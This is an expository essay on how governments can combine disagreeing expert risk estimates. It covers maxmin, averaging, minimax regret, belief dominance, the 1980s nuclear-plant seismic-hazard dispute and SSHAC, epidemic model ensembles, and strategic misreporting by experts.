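Under maxmin, one eccentric expert can determine the decision. If a fourth expert said 90%, the government would pay up to 90 for the precaution, whatever the other three thought. A single outlying expert once had a similar effect on estimates of earthquake risk at American nuclear plants. Experts who know that the highest estimate will decide the policy also have a reason to exaggerate.

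Under maxmin, where the most pessimistic credible expert decides, the decision can depend on how many people the government consults, because a new expert can raise the highest estimate but never lower it. Suppose one qualified expert in twenty would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or more. A panel of three has a 14% chance of including such a person, while a panel of fifty has a 92% chance. Defenders of maxmin can reply that it protects minority views, since a hundred reassuring colleagues can't outvote one person with a good argument. The government can reduce the problem by counting distinct models or arguments instead of people, and by choosing its panel before it hears any estimates, but it still needs a test of who is credible.

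One test is each expert's track record. In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, Yang (2024) imagines that Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain it is mild and Bob remains certain it is severe. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Bob more, because Alice thought an outbreak unlikely. Even for an unprecedented catastrophe, a government can check experts' forecasts of earlier steps, such as how fast an ocean current weakens.

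A government can also ask whether an expert's reasons survive scrutiny. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precedent and simplicity. These criteria exclude people who can't explain how the catastrophe would happen, but a threat can meet them and still be extremely unlikely.

The strength of an expert's evidence matters as well as the size of the estimate. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, compare an activity that someone knows has a 30% chance of wiping out a salmon species with one that they believe, on weak evidence, has an 80% chance. It isn't obvious which activity should be restricted more tightly. Carter and Peterson also ask whether the standard of evidence should fall as the possible damage grows. If the standard stays the same, catastrophes get no special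 treatment. If it falls, someone must decide how bad the damage would be, and an environmental regulator and a construction company will disagree about the salmon. An elected government can at least make that judgment openly, before it knows which experts will benefit.

A third test is to consider only experts to whom the government would give some minimum weight, say 5% of the total. With the other two experts weighted equally, the linear pool already justifies acting once the pessimist's weight reaches about 7.5%, so maxmin changes the decision only if that weight is between 5% and 7.5%. The cut-off can also make the government less cautious than averaging would. If an expert with a weight of 4% were certain of catastrophe, the linear pool would put the probability of catastrophe above 4%, but under the cut-off the government would ignore that expert.

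The simplest way to limit the influence of eccentrics is to discount extreme estimates. If the government dropped the highest and lowest of the three estimates, it would be left with the median and would not act. It also would not act if it followed the second-highest estimate, which in effect requires a second expert to share the concern. Both methods are easy to apply and hard for one person to manipulate, but they ignore the pessimist's reasons. Examining those reasons is better when there is time, as long as the experts on one side don't get to judge the other.

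### When the most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any member can take a risk on everyone's behalf without the others' agreement. For example, several scientists might each be able to publish a discovery that could help someone build a biological weapon. If each member acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic one decides whether everyone faces the risk.

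The danger grows with the size of the group, even if everyone means well and is usually right. If each actor has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that someone goes ahead is 10% with one actor, 41% with five and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the members discuss the decision, allow for whoever is keenest to act having probably overestimated the benefits, or defer to the group. If they defer, the group still needs a rule for deciding. Suppose each of the three experts could launch a technology that would gain 2 but might cause a loss of 100, and their credences are the same as before. Either of the two optimists would launch it if acting alone. The group would also launch it under a majority vote, but not under the linear pool.

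The same arithmetic is a reason not to give every pessimist a veto. If twenty experts each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one, there is an 88% chance that at least one will block it. But wrongly blocking the technology loses 2, and the group can usually reconsider, while wrongly launching it could lose 100 permanently. A veto is therefore easiest to defend when waiting does little harm and can be reversed, and hardest when the delay could itself be catastrophic.

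## What did nuclear regulators do when one expert drove the estimate?

In the 1980s, two groups of experts reached very different estimates of the earthquake danger to nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Part of the gap came from one member of a five-person panel. Officials first left that expert's model out of their calculations, and later changed how they consult experts.

The studies followed a 1982 warning from the US Geological Survey that a major earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere on the east coast. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, to study 69 plant sites. A group of electricity companies paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, for a separate study of 56 of those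 sites.

Both studies estimated seismic hazard, the yearly probability that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. This is not the probability of an accident, because a plant may withstand the shaking. The calculation combines estimates of where and how often earthquakes happen with a ground-motion model, which predicts how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. NRC's 2012 manual for the process that grew out of the dispute, *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*, describes how differently the two groups worked.

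| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed earthquake sources | 11 individual experts | Six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist |
| Who assessed ground motion | Five experts | The project's own staff |
| How they worked | Written questionnaires, no workshops | Workshops and a shared database |

A review panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that the studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order but that Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. They generally differed by less than a factor of two at a ground acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity.

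### Why one expert moved the mean

Livermore's analysts paired every source expert with every ground-motion expert, so their study gave a distribution of possible hazards for each site. Eleven of the 55 pairs included expert 5, whose ground-motion estimates were far outside the range of the other four.

Suppose four models estimate the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth estimates it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 21 in 100,000, and the fifth model accounts for 96% of it. The median is 1 in 100,000 no matter how high the fifth estimate is.

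*Approach Selected* (1992), part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) standard, shows how much expert 5 widened the real distribution. It compares the 85th percentile, which 15% of the estimates exceed, with the median. At 0.2g the typical ratio was 11.2 for Livermore with expert 5, 7.2 without, and 3.5 for EPRI. Expert 5 therefore explains only part of the difference between Livermore and EPRI, since Livermore's ratio was still about twice EPRI's with only the other four experts. EPRI had no ground-motion panel in which an outlier could appear, so its narrower range is not evidence that experts outside the project agreed.

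Livermore later revised its study, but the gap between mean and median remained large at some sites. The figures below are from Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (NRC, 1994). They are the chances in 10,000 per year that ground acceleration exceeds 250 cm/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

| Plant | Mean | Median | Mean divided by median |
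|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | 3.3 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Robinson, South Carolina | 2.3 | 0.31 | 7.2 |
| Seabrook, New Hampshire | 1.7 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| North Anna, Virginia | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.3 |

If a regulator required stronger buildings wherever the yearly chance exceeded 1 in 10,000, three of these plants would need them based on the mean, but none would based on the median. Robinson has the second-highest hazard of the four by the mean and the lowest by the median. For extreme shaking, above 1,000 cm/s², Robinson's mean is 35 times its median and higher than its 85th percentile.

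A regulator who trusted all five ground-motion experts equally and wanted to minimise expected losses should use the mean, which is a linear pool of their views, even though the median is more stable. If expert 5 was right, the median understated the danger. To leave expert 5 out, a regulator therefore needed a reason to distrust that expert's model beyond the fact that it raised the estimate.

### How the Department of Energy left expert 5 out

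The DOE runs nuclear sites, including Savannah River in South Carolina, and needed figures before anyone had settled the dispute. In December 1992 it approved an interim standard, whose amended version is *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1996). The reasoning appears in a section called *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992). The working group decided that neither study's mean should serve as the single estimate of hazard. Livermore's means generally lay above the 85th percentile, so they depended on the highest estimates, which the group thought might be unrealistic. It conceded that this was controversial. It also doubted EPRI's means, because a comparison with past earthquakes suggested that some EPRI teams had set their earthquake rates too low.

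DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) sets out the rule that replaced the means. A site with results from both studies could keep using older estimates or follow these steps:

1. Choose a target probability, such as 1 in 1,000 per year, and read off the ground acceleration that each study's median gives for it, leaving expert 5 out of Livermore's.
2. Take the geometric mean of the two accelerations.
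3. Multiply the result by 1.80 to allow for uncertainty, or by 1.65 for the rarest shaking the standard covered.

If the two medians were 0.10g and 0.16g, for example, their geometric mean would be about 0.13g and engineers would design for 0.23g. The group removed the outlier and then added a safety margin based on the spread between the 15th and 85th percentiles in the two studies, unlike the insurers who simply doubled their hurricane estimates.

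Its evidence for leaving out expert 5 came from Savannah River, where Livermore had begun to revise its results. The preliminary new mean was about eight times lower at 0.2g, and DOE found that the correction without expert 5 matched it better than the one with expert 5. But by then expert 5 had altered the disputed model, and the new results included the change. The match is a fair reason to stop using a model that its own author had revised, but much weaker evidence that the original was wrong. The group was also generalising from one site, although it expected the expert's revision to matter more at sites on rock.

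DOE called the rule a reasonable interim solution and expected later work to show that it was cautious. DOE cancelled the standard in October 2001. A longer-lasting standard, DOE's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (2002), requires sites to use the mean. DOE had lost confidence in two particular means, and it returned to means once it had estimates it trusted more.

### Asking the same experts again

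The NRC took a different course and paid Livermore to question its experts again in 1992. One problem was the form of the original questions. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes happen with the formula

log *N* = *a* − *b* × *m*

where *N* is the number of earthquakes, *m* is their magnitude, and *a* and *b* set the height and slope of the line. Livermore had asked for *a* and *b*, and for the uncertainty in each, without making sure that the two moved together.

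Suppose an expert's best guesses are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, with base-10 logarithms and *N* counted per year. That gives one magnitude-7 earthquake every 10,000 years. Suppose the expert also thinks *a* could be 3.5 and *b* could be 0.9. A computer that combines the values freely will sometimes pair 3.5 with 0.9, which makes magnitude-7 earthquakes 16 times as frequent and magnitude-4 earthquakes eight times as frequent. The expert would probably reject the magnitude-4 rate at once, because people have recorded plenty of small earthquakes. The expert never proposed pairing those values, but the pair still raises the mean.

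In the new interviews, Livermore's staff showed each expert the earthquake record and asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes. Sobel reports that the experts' uncertainty about these rates shrank significantly, but their preferred values hardly changed. The ground-motion experts also met to hear recent research before giving new estimates individually.

The revised mean hazards at 0.2g were 5 to 30 times lower than the originals. The new earthquake rates alone cut them about fivefold. The effect of the new ground-motion estimates ranged from no change to a tenfold cut, depending on the site, so at some plants the questionnaire had distorted the mean more than expert 5 had. Livermore also merged the ground-motion experts' views into one composite model, but tests showed that this did not change the result.

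The National Research Council panel considered the remaining differences between Livermore's and EPRI's figures small enough to count as satisfactory agreement. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 194* notes that Livermore's figures were still systematically higher for shaking with a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to the risk of an accident.

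### Separating advocates from evaluators

In 1993 the NRC, the DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to reconcile the two studies. The committee soon decided that a better method for future studies would be more useful, and it never said which of the two was correct. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out that method. Its main conclusion is that such studies differ because of their procedures, not technical matters.

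The process has four levels, which rise in cost and complexity. At the first three, one person or a small team, called the "technical integrator", makes the assessment. The integrator relies on published work at Level 1, also contacts outside specialists at Level 2, and brings them together in workshops at Level 3. At Level 4, a panel of experts makes assessments, and a facilitator guides their discussions and combines the results. Nuclear plants generally need Level 3 or 4.

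The most important change was to experts' roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator listens to the proponents, challenges them, and judges how much weight each model deserves. The same person can do both jobs, but not at the same time. In a study of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled with the roles.

Evaluators had to represent the range of views that specialists would hold if they knew all the evidence (the "informed technical community"), rather than only their own opinions. A panel of such evaluators does not need a supporter of every theory, because each member is responsible for considering all of them.

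The committee defined outlier experts as those whose interpretations differ greatly from the rest of the panel's and lack good support in logic or data. A lone expert with a strong case is therefore not an outlier. The NRC likewise warns against excluding an interpretation because someone dislikes its results. This approach falls between the DOE's decision to drop expert 5 and a rule that lets the most pessimistic credible expert decide.

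In the example with five models, the unusual one had a fifth of the weight only because its author sat on the panel. If evaluators heard the arguments and gave it 2%, the mean would fall from 21 to 3 in 100,000, and the model would still account for two-thirds of it. If they rejected the model altogether, the mean would be 1 in 100,000. Under the manual, evaluators should leave out models they consider completely unsupported rather than give them a token weight, so a threefold difference in the hazard can depend on whether they judge a model barely defensible or indefensible. A peer-review panel follows the work from beginning to end, but there is no formula for making that judgment.

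An early trial showed that discussion among experts can raise a hazard estimate, not just wear down the pessimists. At the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the shaking expected with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 rose from about 0.28g to 0.45g, mainly because the experts recognised a separate earthquake zone in the region. At Vogtle in Georgia, the mean hazard fell slightly. Two sites are a small sample.

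### The review panel's doubts and the current rules

The National Research Council panel admired the facilitator's role and the workshops, but it was not sure that experts can judge what a whole community thinks about every relevant issue. This is a serious doubt about the original aim, because an evaluator who misjudges colleagues' views adds another error to those in the models.

The panel also found some of the committee's statistics more sophisticated than the data justified. It recommended treating the formulas for combining opinions as examples, and suggested that an informed judgment about how to combine views might be at least as valid. It thought the full process too expensive for anything but critical facilities. It also complained that the committee had not shown in detail how it drew its lessons from earlier studies. This weakens the claim that procedure explains the differences,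 since readers cannot easily check that claim.

Later guidance partly answers the doubt about whether evaluators can tell what the community believes. Evaluators now aim to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", so they assess what the evidence can support instead of what other people believe. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) is the version for new projects. It gives more detailed instructions for the cheaper levels and for deciding when to update an old study, and draws on experience in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

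The sponsors of the two rival studies eventually shared a model. Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S* describes a four-year, $7 million Level 3 study by the NRC, the DOE and EPRI, which finished in 2012 and replaced the source models of the 1980s. In March 2012, according to the NRC's *Issue 199*, the commission asked every American nuclear plant to reassess its seismic hazard.

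For more than 15 years, analysts applied the SSHAC process to earthquake sources and ground motion but often not to site response, the way local soil and rock change the shaking. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2*, applied it to site response at Savannah River and at a site in California. They found that the uncertainty in site response was at least as large as in the parts that earlier studies had examined thoroughly.

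### Why earthquakes have not settled the matter

The fall in Livermore's estimates is strong evidence that the way people question experts can produce a large disagreement. A government whose experts disagree widely should look for faults in the questioning before it chooses a rule for combining their estimates. But no large earthquake has tested Livermore's estimates, so nobody knows whether the revised figures are more accurate or whether expert 5's original model was too pessimistic.

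Years without strong shaking provide little evidence about which estimate is right. Even 50 years at Pilgrim without shaking above 250 cm/s² would favour the median over the revised mean by a factor of only about 1.01. Smaller earthquakes provide more evidence about how often the ground moves, and researchers used them to spot that some EPRI teams might be too optimistic. But extending the pattern of smaller earthquakes to the largest ones still takes judgment.

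According to the 2012 manual, evaluators have no realistic way to prove they have captured the full range of defensible views. Confidence has to come from the rigour of the process and the reviewers' approval, which are reasons to trust the experts' work but don't measure the hazard. From 1991, while experts were still arguing about how much shaking to expect, the NRC had existing plants examined to make sure they could withstand more than they were designed for.

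## Can one action do well whichever expert is right?

Checking that American nuclear plants could withstand extra shaking made sense whichever earthquake estimate was right. A government whose experts disagree can look for similar actions, so that it doesn't have to decide whom to believe.

### Options that lose on every view

The government can start by discarding any option that another beats on every expert's view. Suppose two suppliers sell the same precaution, one for 2 and the other for 3. The experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20% all prefer the cheaper one, so the government can discard the other. Buying at 2 and doing nothing both remain, because each is better on at least one expert's view.

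A compromise can remain an option even if no expert ranks it first. A half-measure that costs 0.8 and halves the risk is worth −0.85, −1.3 and −10.8 on the three experts' views. Two experts prefer doing nothing and the third prefers full protection, but neither option beats the half-measure on all three views. Stewart's two-step rule would exclude the half-measure, because it keeps only actions that are best on some credible view.

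Baker, Bosetti and Salo call this test belief dominance. In *Finding common ground when experts and models disagree* (2022), they contrast it with averaging and ambiguity-averse rules, which resolve the disagreement mathematically and produce a single recommendation. A government can safely discard the dominated options under most such rules, including the linear pool, maxmin, the smooth model and minimax regret, because at least one option that is best under the rule always remains.

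### Energy research under nine beliefs

Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*, applied the test to public spending on energy research. They considered the 243 portfolios possible with low, medium or high funding for each of five technologies: solar, nuclear, electricity from biomass, biofuels, and carbon capture and storage. Teams at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts and FEEM, an Italian research institute, had separately asked experts how far such funding would improve each technology. The estimates of climate damage came from three economic models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. Pairing each survey with each model gave nine beliefs. Under each belief, the researchers calculated every portfolio's expected total cost, including research, emissions cuts and climate damage.

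With a carbon tax of $125 a tonne, 16 of the 243 portfolios survived. All 16 had high funding for solar and for electricity from biomass, so a government could set those two budgets without choosing between the beliefs. The nuclear budget still depended on the model. Almost every weighting of the surveys favoured high nuclear funding ($178 million a year) under DICE and medium funding ($19 million) under FUND and PAGE. The tax keeps warming below 2.5°C, and in that range DICE shows the most damage from extra warming, while FUND shows a net benefit.

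The surviving portfolios still range in annual budget from $81 million to $511 million, according to a draft of the study *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*. A government needs a further rule to choose among them. Weighting all nine beliefs equally selects a portfolio with medium nuclear funding, and minimax regret selects the same portfolio but with high nuclear funding. The draft also scores each portfolio under each belief, from 0 for the worst portfolio to 1 for the best, and eight of the surviving portfolios score at least 0.7 under every belief.

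With a tax of $50 a tonne, 37 portfolios survived the test. With no climate policy, 56 did, because the damage models' estimates differ more when emissions are higher. The test is therefore less effective at narrowing the choice when the disagreement has larger consequences. Leaving ties aside, consulting another expert can add portfolios to the list of survivors but never remove them.

The case for solar is only as strong as the nine beliefs behind it, and their agreement could be spurious unanimity. The surveys date from 2008 to 2014, and Kanyako and colleagues note that such surveys have tended to underestimate progress in solar and overestimate it in nuclear. Wind power was also left out, and including it might have weakened the case for solar.

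### Changing the experts' weights

Another approach is to start with equal weights and see how far they can shift before the best action changes. Athanassoglou and Bosetti measure the distance between a set of weights *w* and equal weights for *N* experts as:

*b* = √[(*w*₁ − 1/*N*)² + (*w*₂ − 1/*N*)² + … + (*w*ₙ − 1/*N*)²]

The distance *b* is 0 when every expert counts equally. As the government raises the limit on *b*, it considers more lopsided weightings. With three experts, one can have all the weight once the limit reaches 0.82. In the three-expert example, the linear pool favours the precaution for every weighting with *b* up to about 0.32, so a government that stays within that limit needn't agree on exact weights.

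Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied the method to European Union spending on solar research. Fourteen experts estimated the cost of solar electricity in 2030 if the EU kept its spending constant, raised it by half or doubled it. The table shows the expected net benefit in billions of dollars. The last two columns allow any weights.

| Research spending | Equal weights | Worst weights | Best weights |
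|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| Raised by half | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

In the worst case the money achieves nothing. The government then decides how much weight to give the worst case relative to the best, as in the Hurwicz criterion. Doubling spending is the best option for almost every combination of *b* and pessimism. Even if any weights are allowed, unchanged spending looks better only when the worst case counts for more than about 93%. Raising spending by half is never the best option. Large benefits arrive only if solar electricity costs less than about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and most of the experts thought that doubling spending had a good chance of achieving this.

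Three of the 14 experts disagreed completely. Using only their estimates, raising spending by half is usually the best option and doubling it never is. The main result doesn't show this because the method finds the best and worst weights for each option separately, so it may evaluate doubling using one expert's view and unchanged spending using another's. A government using the method should also check what happens if a small group of dissenters is right.

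### Minimax regret

An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best available action if a given expert is right. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. If the 20% expert is right, doing nothing is worth −20 and buying the precaution −2, so doing nothing has a regret of 18. If the 0.1% expert is right, buying has a regret of 1.9. Because 1.9 is less than 18, the government buys the precaution.

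Minimax regret justifies paying up to about 10, more than the 7 justified by the linear pool and less than the 20 justified by maxmin. It is less one-sided than maxmin because it also counts money wasted on a needless precaution as a regret. But the middle expert again has no influence on the price.

The rule's main weakness is that adding an option the government won't choose can change its choice between the others. Suppose the precaution costs 9, and somebody proposes scrapping the country's existing defences, which would save 4 but double the risk.

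| Action | Largest regret before the proposal | Largest regret after it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Do nothing | 11 | 11 |
| Scrap existing defences | – | 27 |

The proposal to scrap the defences makes the government switch from buying the precaution to doing nothing. On the most optimistic view, scrapping the defences is worth 3.8, so buying now falls 12.8 short of the best option. Maxmin and the linear pool would not switch between buying and doing nothing, because they score each action on its own. A new option that the government also rejects is a weak reason to give up protection, even if it reveals a real lost opportunity. A lobby that opposed the precaution could exploit the rule by proposing something reckless, so a government should fix the list of options before using the rule.

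### Waiting for a test

So far we have assumed that the government can decide only once, but often it can take a small step, learn something and decide again. Suppose a test costs 0.2 and raises an alarm 90% of the time if the catastrophe is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't. The government could run the test and buy the precaution only after an alarm.

| View | Do nothing | Buy now | Test first |
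|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.1 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 1% | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 20% | −20 | −2 | −2.7 |
| Linear pool | −7.0 | −2 | −1.2 |

On the pooled view, the chance of an alarm is 15.6%, so the government expects to spend 0.3 on the precaution, lose 0.7 from dangers the test misses, and pay 0.2 for the test. The total of 1.2 is lower than the expected loss from either acting now or doing nothing. If the test were free, it would cut the expected loss from 2 to 1.0, so the information is worth 1.0, and the government should pay no more than that for it. Testing is also close to the best option on every view, with a largest regret of 0.7. Under maxmin, the government would still buy the precaution at once.

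This assumes that waiting is safe. Waiting stops being worthwhile once a coming catastrophe has more than about a one in eight chance of striking before the test result arrives. If that chance is 25%, testing first is worth −2.8 on the pooled view, so the government should buy now. A poor test isn't worth waiting for either. If the test were right only 60% of the time, the pooled probability of catastrophe would still be 4.8% after a reassuring result, so the government would buy regardless of the result.

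Because the government could not recover from the catastrophe, waiting is easier to justify if it can protect itself in the meantime with a step it can reverse. Suppose it buys the precaution now, runs the original test and, if there is no alarm, can sell the precaution back for 1.5, most of what it paid. The expected cost is then only 1.6, even if the danger is as great after the wait as before.

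The experts may still disagree about what to do after seeing the result. An alarm raises the most optimistic expert's credence only to 0.9%, still below the threshold. A reassuring result lowers the most pessimistic expert's credence only to 2.7%, still above it. Both could therefore keep giving the same advice. The government should agree in advance on triggers, the findings that will make it act, stop or reconsider. The American swine flu programme of 1976 had no such review points.

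### Regret after learning

New information can also make a cautious government regret its decision rule. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) shows how this can happen to a government that follows the experts when they agree and the most pessimistic expert when they don't. In the paper's example, the government must choose between two policies. The experts agree that there is a one in three chance that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, but disagree about how to divide the remaining probability between medium and high.

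| Policy | Low sensitivity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The second policy is worth 6.7 whichever expert is right. The first is worth between 3.3 and 10, depending on the expert, so the government cautiously chooses the second. Then it learns whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies are worth 10. If it isn't, the chance that sensitivity is low lies between one in three and certainty. The first policy is then worth at least 3.3 and the second could be worth nothing, so the government now prefers the first. It chose the second policy even though it knew beforehand that neither answer would make it favour that policy.

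This problem appears when the government settles disagreements by following the most pessimistic expert; unanimity alone does not cause it. Bastianello and colleagues remove the problem by adding imaginary experts, each of whom combines one real expert's forecast of the news with other experts' views of what would follow from it. The government then chooses the first policy from the start.

This solution has a serious drawback. The real experts all put the chance of low sensitivity at one in three, but the imaginary ones put it anywhere from one in nine to certainty. In another of the paper's examples, the enlarged panel makes the government choose a policy that yields 10 only if sensitivity is low, even though every real expert prefers the second policy. A government that can bind itself would do better to choose a complete plan at the start, including what it will do after each possible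 finding, and keep to it.

### Epidemic models that agree on rankings

Experts who disagree about the size of a danger may still agree on the best response. For *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 teams to model the same imaginary American county of about 100,000 people early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams used 17 models to compare four rules for reopening non-essential workplaces: immediately, two weeks after cases peaked, when cases fell below 5% of their peak, or not within six months.

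The models produced very different numbers of infections but mostly ranked the four rules in the same order. Staying closed was best for health and opening at once was worst. In the average of the teams' forecasts, the median was 8,527 infections for staying closed and 48,100 for opening at once.

The researchers had thought the 5% rule might protect health almost as well as staying closed. But it reduced infections by 66%, compared with 82% for staying closed, and still kept workplaces shut for a median of 129 of 184 days. No rule did well on both health and days of closure, so agreement among the models did not show how to weigh one against the other.

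The exercise also showed why a government should check its triggers against every model. The 5% rule originally set the trigger at 1%, but in several models cases never fell that low, so workplaces would never have reopened. The teams had also counted days of closure from different starting dates, and a discussion between two rounds of modelling resolved the discrepancy.

An earlier study of Ebola, *Essential information* (Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2017), found a similar pattern. It ran 37 published models of an outbreak in a population of 10,000. Their projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases, but making funerals safer was among the two best of five measures in 29 models, and reducing transmission in the community was among the two best in 33.

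Li and colleagues then calculated the value of information. Knowing which model was right would have reduced expected cases by 11%. Knowing only what kind of model was right, such as whether it should treat funerals separately, would have achieved 82% of that reduction. Knowing only roughly how large the outbreak would be would have achieved 12% of it, although people had argued most about the outbreak's size. Information can be worth more when money is limited. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties*, which added costs and budgets to the Ebola problem, found that information could reduce expected cases by more than 50%.

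These rankings depend on what the modellers assume each measure can achieve. Li and colleagues first assumed a 30% change from every measure, and safer funerals ranked first in 22 models. When they assumed community transmission could fall by 50%, reducing community transmission ranked first in 32. Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024), in *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?*, studied the pattern with 2,091 versions of a simple epidemic model and 14 rounds of real COVID-19 projections. They suggest that when only a few models are available, rankings may be more reliable than quantities. But their simulated models all shared the same assumptions about how well the measures worked, which makes their rankings more likely to agree.

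Similar models can also be wrong together. In December 2021, the British government's scientific advisers projected that COVID-19 deaths would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day if restrictions stayed the same. They did, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* attributes the error to too much reliance on one type of model.

For an unprecedented catastrophe, agreement on rankings is more useful for choosing between precautions than for deciding whether to take any. The three experts all accept that the precaution would reduce the risk, but whether it is worth 2 depends on the size of the risk, which they disagree about.

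### When no option does well on every view

Sometimes no action does well whichever expert is right, for example when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. The government can look for a new option or a better test, but it may not have time for either.

An option can also be robust only in the sense that it does equally badly whichever expert is right. Suppose a town can afford one full-height flood wall. One engineer is certain the flood will come from the north, and another is certain it will come from the south. A full-height wall would prevent the entire loss of 100 if built on the correct side, and none of it otherwise. For the same money, the town could build half-height walls on both sides, which would reduce the loss to 80 wherever the flood came from.

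Under both maxmin and minimax regret, the town would build the half-height walls, because their worst loss and largest regret are 80, compared with 100 for either full wall. But both engineers expect the half-height walls to fail badly. If the town trusted the two engineers equally, its expected loss with a full wall on just one side would be only 50, so it would do better to pick a side and risk being wrong.

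## Will experts report what they believe if their numbers decide policy?

An expert who knows how a government will combine its experts' estimates can work out which number to report to get the policy they prefer. Suppose the government acts if the combined estimate is above 2%, two experts say 0.1% and 1%, and a third believes 3%.

| Rule | Result if the third expert says 3% | Result if the third expert says 5% | Report needed to trigger action |
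|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.4% | 2.03% | Above 4.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.7% | 0.8% | Above about 46% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | None |
| Highest estimate | 3% | 5% | Above 2% |

If the arithmetic mean decides, the third expert, who believes the risk is 3%, can get the precaution by reporting 5% but not by reporting 3%. The expert may not feel dishonest, because exaggerating brings the group's figure closer to 3%. If the median decides, nothing this expert reports can raise it above 1%. If the highest estimate decides, any expert can trigger the precaution by reporting more than 2%, whatever they believe.

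Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if someone can move the group's probability towards their own by misreporting. The definition covers whether people could do this, not whether they want to, and some experts never will.

If every expert exaggerates to move the mean, pessimists have more room to do so. An expert who believes 0.1% can report no lower than zero, which barely changes the mean, while a colleague can report up to 100%. Suppose the original experts, at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, each want the mean as close as possible to their own belief. The two optimists will report zero and the pessimist will report 60%, which makes the mean exactly 20%. None of them can then do better by changing their answer. Averaging strategic experts therefore gives the same result here as letting the most pessimistic one decide.

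The geometric mean gives optimists the advantage, because a single report of zero makes the result zero. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that, under its definition of strategic reporting, a rule can't be immune to manipulation if it also treats experts equally, returns their shared estimate when they all agree, and gives the same result whether it combines their estimates before or after they update on new evidence.

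### What a biased expert can credibly say

The government could allow for an expert's bias, but the expert would anticipate this. Economists call communication "cheap talk" when lying carries no direct penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that, in cheap talk, an expert who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different action can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

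Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 10%, and the government wants its spending to match the risk. An expert knows the exact risk but wants spending suited to a risk one percentage point higher. If the government believed the expert's exact figure, the expert would add a point. If the government subtracted a point to compensate, the expert would add two.

The expert can credibly send two messages, "low" for risks below 3% and "high" for risks above. The government then plans for the middle of the reported range, 1.5% or 6.5%. If the risk is exactly 3%, the expert wants the government to plan for 4%, which is equally far from 1.5% and 6.5%. Below 3% the expert prefers the government's response to "low", and above 3% its response to "high", so lying doesn't help. The low range is narrower, so reassurance from an expert who favours precaution is more informative than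 a warning.

The expert can send more precise messages when their aims are closer to the government's. If the expert wanted spending suited to a risk only 0.2 points higher, five ranges would be possible. If the difference were 2.5 points or more, the government would learn nothing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, an expert can reveal everything if they share the decision-maker's aims, but nothing useful if their aims are directly opposed.

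Consulting a second expert helps most if that expert has the opposite bias to the first. Suppose the second expert also knows the risk but wants spending suited to a risk one percentage point lower than the true one. Together, the two can credibly tell the government which of three ranges the risk falls in, with boundaries at 2% and 8%. This reduces the government's average squared error by 37%.

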